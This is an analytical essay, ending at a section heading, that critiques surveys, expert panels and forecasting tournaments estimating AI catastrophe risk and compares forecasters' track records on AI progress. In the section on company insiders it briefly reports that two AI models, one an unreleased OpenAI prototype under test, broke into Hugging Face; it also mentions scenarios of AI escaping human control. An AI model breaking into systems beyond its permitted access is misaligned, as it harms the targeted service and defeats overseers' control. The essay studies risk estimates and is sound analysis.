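Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines will outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning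 researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions on extinction named no mechanism. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face ignored the invitation because she doesn't do extra work for strangers, and she suspects that people with fewer emails to answer, often junior ones, are overrepresented. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

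Dietterich is right that the question with five outcomes assumes such machines will exist. A researcher who thinks there is only a 50% chance of that should halve her answer to get an overall probability. The three questions in the table don't make this assumption, yet their medians are about the same. This suggests either that most respondents expect such machines eventually or that many gave a number to mean "small but real" whichever version they saw. Dietterich's refusal to take part may matter more than his objection, because if many other sceptics also refused, the published figures are too high.

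Grace answered the critics in 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have known that extinction would come up. People could view at most three pages of questions without answering any, and about 15% of those who viewed them left at that stage. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Only 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so roughly 10% at most were safety researchers.

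Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought about those impacts "very little" or "a little". Their median for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%. Someone who can hardly remember thinking about a subject is unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey in order to promote it. People who had thought about it a lot gave a somewhat higher median of 9%. (Grace and colleagues also report that 71% of this second group put extremely bad outcomes above 10%. That must be an error, because they report a median of 5% for the same group on the same question.)

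This evidence shows that a surplus of worried people didn't produce the 5%, but it does less to rule out a shortage of sceptics. Suppose that some non-respondents stayed away because of their views and would all have given less than 5%, while the rest resemble the respondents. On the question with five outcomes, these sceptics would have to make up about 16% of non-respondents to bring the median below 5%. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, it asked people who declined to take part to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them (17%) wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. Grace thinks the true share is probably below 10%. Twelve replies are too few to rule out a missing group large enough to lower the median. Even if there is such a group, including it would most likely lower the median slightly, not bring it to zero.

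Other gaps in the sample lower the estimates. People who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates but were less likely than average to respond, so a representative sample would include more of their high answers.

In June 2026 AI Impacts still listed the results of the 2024 survey as "coming soon", so the most recent figures from this series date from October 2023, before most of the progress that now shapes the debate.

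### What researchers worry about most

The team at University College London asked researchers an open-ended question about their main worry and sorted 3,718 answers by topic. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Existential risk came to 3.4%, or about 126 people. Another 4.0% mentioned keeping AI aligned or under control and 1.0% mentioned disempowerment, so at most 8.4% raised anything close to the case for danger. One person worried about malicious use wrote that a rogue superintelligence like HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, didn't worry them at all, unlike people who use much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit. According to AI Impacts, which runs the rival survey, only 4% of the people invited responded, and the London team didn't make clear how it chose whom to invite.

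Even with a perfect sample, the 3.4% would not conflict with a median of 5%. If 100 researchers all worried most about misinformation and all gave extinction a 5% chance, none would name existential risk in answer to the open question, but their median estimate of its probability would be 5%. The 2023 survey had a similar result. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, the spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% of respondents choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, while the same body of researchers gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment.

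Karanam's headline therefore goes further than the data. The London survey does show that very few researchers bring up extinction unprompted, which counts against the idea that the field is preoccupied with it. It also raises a doubt about the 5% figure, since many of the people who gave it had probably never tried to estimate the risk before they filled out a questionnaire.

In their 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues asked 671 of the respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research. About 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Yet 57.8% of the survey's respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If the 671 are typical, at least one researcher in eight held both views. So an engineer who complains that the public misunderstands AI may still think the risk is more than negligible, and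 a listener can find out by asking for a probability.

### Forecasts from a standing panel

Surveys like these collect quick answers, mostly to questions that nobody will be able to check for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to encourage more careful answers. Since June 2025, it has asked the same people new questions about once a month. They write out their reasons, and the institute can check many of the forecasts later. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

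These professions differed little in their forecasts of AI progress. The institute compared each pair of expert groups on each question, and only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Individuals differed much more. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. If the same is true of catastrophic risk, which those early questions didn't cover, then knowing that someone is an economist or works in industry should tell you very little about what he thinks.

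The panel turned to catastrophe in its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The question was about a global catastrophe caused by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these probabilities from the median expert:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

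LEAP's question is about deaths, even if humanity later recovers, while the 2023 questions were about extinction or permanent disempowerment, so these figures are not a suitable check on the 5% from 2023.

The same experts put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time for society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would get that large, because some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public 35%.

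To get a single figure for global catastrophe by 2100, a reader has to weight the two scenarios. If she thinks rapid progress is 40% likely and slow progress 60% likely, the figure is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%. If she thinks rapid progress is 80% likely, it is 8.4%. These figures are rough, because they leave out anything between the two scenarios and medians don't combine exactly. The slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant in 2030 but rarely solves hard research problems, already looks too slow, since AI was producing new results in theoretical physics by early 2026. But the rapid scenario requires AI to match or surpass the best people at physical tasks as well as mental ones, so doubting the slow scenario isn't enough reason to accept the rapid one.

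LEAP's first report, in 2025, seemed to supply the missing weight. It stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But the institute hadn't asked for that probability. It had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of what had happened. A blogger known as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Take an expert who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the panel's vote is:

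0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

So an answer of 36% could come from someone whose real estimate is 23%. Some panellists also misread the question, as at least one superforecaster has admitted, so nobody can infer what people believed from their answers.

The institute corrected the wording but said the main findings stood. It defended the question because a forecast of a vote can be scored for accuracy, whereas people in 2030 may still disagree about how rapid progress was. Both points are fair, but the 23% still can't be used as the weight in the calculation above. The error doesn't affect the catastrophe figures, because the institute asked directly how likely a catastrophe was. The panel returned to the timing of rapid progress in spring 2026, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

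### Groups that had already made up their minds

The highest estimates come from people who gathered because of the subject. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and no answer was below 5%.

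That median is five times the one from the 2023 survey, but selection alone could explain the difference. In 2023 one researcher in ten gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 25% or more. If only that tenth went to work on AI safety, a survey of people in the field would have a median of at least 25%, even if none of them had learned anything their former colleagues didn't know. The attendees may still be right, and most have probably spent far longer on the arguments than a typical AI researcher. But a meeting like this would produce a high number whether the danger was large or small, so the number is very weak evidence about the danger, and a reader will learn more from the attendees' reasons.

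The attendees didn't all have the same event in mind either. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, found even higher estimates in the Harvard audience. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was also the speaker, presenting his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% range before he began and in the 60% to 80% range about an hour later. The respondents were not AI experts. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, only eight were academics, and half worked outside universities.

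Answers to one question show unusually clearly who came to the talk. Before it began, Kestin and Soares asked the audience whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, and 93% did. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in a 2024 survey, and 70% of American voters did in a 2023 poll.

The way the probability question was asked probably raised the answers as well. Kestin and Soares took the wording from the 2023 survey but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which rules out one of the main ways a catastrophe might be avoided. They also replaced the blank for a number with seven ranges. People who have no idea often choose the middle option, which here was 40% to 60%.

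The rise in estimates during the evening came mostly from newcomers. Of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to show that expertise protects anyone from persuasion, but a listener who hears a powerful talk for the first time might wait a week before settling on an estimate.

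### A much smaller catastrophe

Two surveys can also use the same word for events of very different sizes. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. LEAP's median expert, however, gave a global catastrophe by 2030 only a 1% chance, even if progress was rapid.

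Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it involved more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. A global catastrophe today would need over 800 times as many deaths. Covid-19 would have passed the Delphi threshold several times over but come nowhere near the other. The financial threshold is even easier to reach. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses for 2025. Five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion, though AI is responsible for only part of those losses.

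The top category also has no upper limit. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* defines it as running from a million deaths to an "existential threat to humanity". An expert worried about a huge financial fraud and one worried about extinction would have ticked the same box, so nobody can recover a probability of existential catastrophe from their answers.

The figures are also means, which a few very high answers can pull up. The categories overlap, since an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The percentages therefore can't be combined as if the 24 risks were independent, which would put the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years above 90%. Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies, and that a small change in the scale could move a risk across the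 10% line. Their work is more useful for comparing the risks with one another, which was its purpose.

### Percentages and odds

The largest effect of format appeared in another 2023 study, in which Karger and colleagues surveyed college graduates about human extinction by 2100. When 912 of them answered in percentages, the median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the researchers first gave examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for each risk in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Estimates for AI also fell almost a millionfold.

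Each format probably pushes answers in its own direction. People asked for a percentage think in whole numbers from 0 to 100, and even 1% is a large probability for human extinction. People who have just read about lightning think in odds of one in hundreds of thousands. But the lower answers aren't obviously more sensible. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 15 million in every period as long as 2023 to 2100, humanity's expected survival time would be more than a billion years, compared with about a million for a typical mammal species. At 5% per period, it would be only about 1,500 years, which isn't absurd for a species that recently acquired nuclear weapons, but isn't obviously right either.

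AI Impacts offers several reasons to think that AI researchers' answers wouldn't drop in the same way. A researcher who believed the chance was 0.0001% and wanted to write a whole number would put 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see why she would put 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and those answers can't all be clumsy ways of writing a tiny number. People who have thought longer about AI risk give similar or higher estimates. Their estimates should be lower if a few examples of rare events were enough to change people's minds for good, because they would have come across such comparisons. AI Impacts also points out that the effect had been seen only once.

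The first two reasons are good answers to the idea that people round up. They are less convincing if many respondents had no particular number in mind and based their answers on cues in the form, as the answers about losing control and about tasks and occupations suggest. The third reason is weaker, since people who think the risk is tiny may stop thinking about it. The obvious test is to ask a random half of the next large sample of AI researchers the "1 in X" question, with the same examples. If their median stayed near 1 in 20, the 5% would deserve much more trust.

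Until someone runs that test, it is safer to rely on comparisons between answers in the same format than on the answers themselves. LEAP's experts gave a probability of 10% for rapid progress and 2% for slow progress, and that fivefold ratio might hold in another format even if the percentages did not. The 5% from 2023 is good evidence that many AI researchers do not rule out an existential catastrophe, but poor evidence that the chance is 5% rather than 1% or 15%, because researchers who contradict themselves when the wording changes can't be measuring it that finely.

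## Check the forecasting records

Some of the people who have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe have also made forecasts on questions whose answers are now known. Those forecasts give readers something like the track record that Goldman thought a novice should look for.

### How to score a probability

A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance isn't wrong if the day stays dry, so a single forecast shows very little. Over many forecasts, the usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average of this quantity:

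(probability given − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If you think the chance of rain is 70%, your expected score is 0.21 if you say 70% and 0.30 if you say 100%.

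You can also compare two forecasters by dividing the probability one gave to what happened by the probability the other gave. This ratio is again a Bayes factor, here used to judge whose forecasts to trust.

Both methods work for forecasts of rain but not for forecasts of extinction. Suppose one person puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and another puts it at 0.38%. If humanity survives, the second person will have done better by a factor of only about 1.03 (0.9962 ÷ 0.97). If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Even if 0.38% were exactly right, we would need to see the outcomes in about 120 independent worlds like ours before we could expect the results to favour it by 10 to 1.

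So people rely on forecasters' records on other questions, and it is unclear how far those records apply. Superforecasters earned their name mostly on questions that resolved within a couple of years. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that tournament organisers write such questions to be unambiguous and measurable, unlike most real problems, and that superforecasters are about 1.5% of a group who volunteered out of interest. Skill in one subject doesn't necessarily transfer to another, according to the review of research in *AIA Forecaster* (2025). An analysis of about a million settled forecasts found that crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened across 12 subjects, but EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

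### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best attempt to get round these problems took place between June and October 2022. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, describe how they asked specialists and superforecasters to forecast threats to humanity and then to argue with each other about them. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. (The summary that Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute swaps these two numbers, but its own table includes answers from 88 superforecasters.)

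People worked through four stages, refining their forecasts in teams and writing out their reasons, and the organisers offered prizes for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Paying for accuracy was harder because, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes, nobody can collect a prize if the world has ended. For questions about years after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say.

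These were the median estimates for AI:

| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a global catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |

The experts' figure for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Neither figure includes permanent disempowerment, which also counts as an existential catastrophe.

Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions because they would never face an embarrassing result. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

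Participants had more mundane explanations. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous users, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another doubted that people settle such complicated questions in a comment thread. In addition, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the AI experts in this tournament were probably more worried than AI researchers in general. Only 29 of the AI experts answered the question about extinction.

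Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers, favoured those who were less worried. The five AI experts who did best on it, a fifth of the group, gave a median of 0.24% for extinction, less than a tenth of the figure for AI experts as a whole. Superforecasters did better than experts on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent years discussing forecasts with each other. The ability to predict colleagues' answers seems a poor substitute for knowing whether AI will cause extinction.

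### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

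But individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everybody's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, such as the use of a weapon, that didn't happen. A rule like "nothing will change" can have an excellent record and still miss a rare disaster, as the shuttle managers found.

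Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that occurred on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
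| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Multiplying the four ratios together gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but this overstates the evidence because the four results weren't independent. All four followed largely from language models improving much faster than people expected in 2022. A superforecaster who had learned the MATH result in advance would surely have raised her other three forecasts. If we instead count all four as a single piece of evidence, the ratio is about 3 to 1, a typical value from the last column. The right figure is between the two, and I expect most forecasters would put it near the lower end.

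Another possibility is that specialists tend to expect their own field to move fast, and that the experts were right because AI did, rather than because they understood it well. Specialists in climate technology were too optimistic about their own field, and by more than the superforecasters were. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the climate specialists forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, when the true amount was 0.01 million.

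### Speed and danger

If a reader trusted the two groups equally, she would average their estimates of extinction from AI and get 1.7%. If she used the AI results to decide whom to trust, favoring the group with the higher estimate by a factor of 3 would raise her figure to 2.3%, and a factor of 65 would raise it to 3.0%. Either adjustment would be a mistake, because the four results are about how fast AI improves, and she wants to know how dangerous it will be.

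The participants' answers show how much of their disagreement was about how fast AI would advance. Hadshar and the institute's researchers report that, in a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. (AGI here meant, roughly, cheap AI that can fully replace human labour.) The superforecasters who replied had given a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI without this assumption, and gave 1% for extinction with it. The AI experts' figure rose from 2% to 6%.

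So a superforecaster who now accepts that she badly underestimated AI has a reason to move towards 1%, and perhaps further if AGI comes long before 2070. That would be a large change for her, but 1% is still only a sixth of the experts' figure. The remaining disagreement is about what very capable AI would do and whether people could stop it. Of the four links in the case for catastrophe, the AI results scored so far are evidence only about capability, so goals, control and society's response remain as uncertain as before.

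The institute also checked whether more accurate forecasters were more or less worried. It sorted participants into quarters by their accuracy on the settled questions and compared their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero. But the people most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-run questions, and scoring forecasts for the next few years can't show which side is more accurate if both expect much the same things in that time. The correlations therefore don't prove that the two sides are equally credible.

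### The record since 2025

More recent forecasts also tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he co-founded 80,000 Hours, an organisation that encourages people to work on risks from AI.

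Todd sits on the LEAP panel and expected faster AI progress than most of its members. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

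The worst misses were in mathematics. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024 and has now published results. According to Todd, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and Todd himself had given only a 7% chance of that happening by the end of 2027. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict rapid progress of this kind, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Marcus says much the same about extinction by 2030. His mistake about mathematics is a good reason to discount his forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but he could easily be right about extinction by 2030, because that is a different question with a very short deadline.

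Todd's favourable view of company leaders depends on how he scores their predictions. He advises that if a leader said something would happen in six months, you should have expected it in six to 18. The website AI Forecast Ledger gives no credit for predictions that come true late. Its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions, of which only the one about the Olympiad gold medal had come true. Three of the misses were about what would happen by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI that agents would join the workforce, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human. The fourth was Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably worse than average, and five is a very small sample. Still, anyone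 who relies on Hinton's judgement about the next few decades should know that his prediction about radiologists was wrong.

#### A scenario that ran ahead of events

The best-known forecast from the worried side is *AI 2027*, a detailed story published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the people behind the story, estimates that progress on measurable things in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that rate, events that the story puts a year away would take about 18 months.

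Some predictions were more accurate than others. The story predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

A grade like this leaves a lot of room for judgement. If Lifland and Kokotajlo had averaged over single predictions instead of over categories, their score would have been 75%, or 84% using the median. To their credit, they chose the method that gave the lower score. One important measure, the length of programming task that AI can reliably complete, was at either 104% or only 66% of the predicted speed, depending on whether you correct an error in the graph they originally published.

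They later raised the overall figure to about 75%, and have kept revising their forecasts. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, the group thought AI was speeding up progress more than the story had predicted for that date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used an estimate from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI. Those numbers put the speed-up due to AI five months ahead of the story. The five-month figure is much less certain than it sounds, because METR's range for the overall speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3 times.

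So far, *AI 2027* appears to have forecast AI progress too fast by roughly a quarter to a third, in a period when nearly everyone else's forecasts were too slow. The part of its scenario that matters most for this question, where people lose control of the AI, can't be checked yet.

#### How worried forecasters did on a single year

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast what would happen in 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Three-quarters of the group gave at least a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better than people would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. If people who worry about AI tend to exaggerate what it can do, this group's forecasts should have been far too high.

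| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
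| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts weren't too high overall. The forecasters clearly overestimated AI on only one test, and their largest error was to expect about half the revenue that the companies earned. They did overestimate how far the public would come to share their concern. They did well on FrontierMath, where they expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Months later, Todd, who was ahead of most of the LEAP panel, expected only 32% by the end of 2026.

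But the most alarmed members of the group were not more accurate than the rest. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

A few of the questions were more directly about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI rates its models for their ability to help with various kinds of harm, and the survey asked whether those ratings would rise. Forecasters gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting on their own, and both ratings rose. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from "medium" to "high", a level that could mean a model gives real help to someone with basic training. That rating rose too. Even these worried forecasters underestimated one of the concrete dangers, although a model that could help a person build a weapon is still a long way from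 one that escapes human control.

#### Forecasters change their minds

In spring 2026 the LEAP panel forecast again, as it had in its first wave, how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. The scale puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed.

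The superforecasters had started with much lower forecasts of AI progress than the experts and raised them the most, as you would hope from people who are good at learning from mistakes. On some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts do. The median superforecaster chose 2028 as the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, while the median expert chose 2030. Both groups may still be underestimating progress. They expected AI to handle tasks of about three and a half hours at this success rate by the end of 2026, but METR published a result of three hours and six minutes while the survey was still open.

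Even so, about 70% of the panel's superforecasters and 58% of its experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. In 2026, LEAP's experts gave a 0.3% chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). That is close to the 0.35% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022. The comparison is loose because these were different people, but four years of surprises about the speed of AI progress don't seem to have led to much higher estimates of near-term danger.

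### Who set the questions and marked the answers

The choice of questions strongly affects which forecasters look wise. A tournament about benchmark scores would make the people who expected rapid progress look best, while one about jobs and economic growth might favour people who expected little to change. Todd points out that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and there haven't been any. A practitioner who said in 2024 that AI would be slow to change ordinary business has a better record than the benchmark results suggest.

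The people who write or mark forecasting questions often have a view of their own. The questions in the survey that Epoch reviewed follow the *AI 2027* picture of the future, and about half are on benchmarks related to AI research. The AI Digest ran the survey, recruited most of the forecasters through its newsletter and posts on X, and wrote the review with Epoch and the AI Futures Project. Todd, Lifland and Kokotajlo marked their own forecasts. The survey relied on OpenAI's judgment of whether its models had become more dangerous, so the question about persuasion could no longer be answered after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks in April 2025.

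These arrangements don't make the results false. Most of the scores and revenue figures are easy to check, and Todd and the AI Futures Project both published mistakes they could have kept quiet about. The Forecasting Research Institute set its tournament questions in 2022, before anyone knew the answers. It found the same underestimation of AI as Todd did, so the finding about speed doesn't depend on one sympathetic grader.

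The next large batch of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, who popularised the paper clip argument, will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Using a named judge avoids years of argument about definitions, but it means the forecasters were partly predicting what Bostrom would say.

The people who worry about AI have their best forecasting record on capability. Nardo (2026), who shares the worry, acknowledges this in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. Kokotajlo's earlier predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like* were mostly right about the technology and mostly wrong about politics, geopolitics and culture. Nardo expects those subjects to matter more and more to how AI turns out, and the methods that worked for capability, such as extending a line on a graph, often fail there. Whether governments and companies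 would act in time is a political question, so a listener who hears a confident answer from either side should ask for the speaker's record of forecasting politics.

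## Allow for what company insiders know and stand to gain

Company leaders have forecast AI progress better than most people, probably in part because they see new models first. They also stand to make a lot of money from those models. When a company insider gives a warning or a reassurance, listeners should ask what he has seen that outsiders can't, and whether he would have said the same thing even if he didn't believe it.

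### What insiders can and can't know

Staff at the leading companies use new models weeks before the public does and see early training data on later models months ahead, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Nobody outside the company could test that model, so OpenAI's staff had better evidence than anyone else about what its next products could do.

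Insiders also see how models behave in internal tests. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and without the accident outsiders might never have heard of it. But insiders miss things too. Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

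Insiders know most about how their company makes safety decisions. The Anthropic researcher who put the risk at more than 10% over ten years is Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team. He also wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. He is well placed to know whether his company has a plan, but his 10% estimate covers all four links in the case for catastrophe, and insiders have a clear advantage only on capability.

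Insiders also know more than outsiders about what new models can do only for a while. If someone was alarmed in 2023 mainly because of a secret model, outsiders have long since been able to use that model, or a better one, and see whether it alarms them.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

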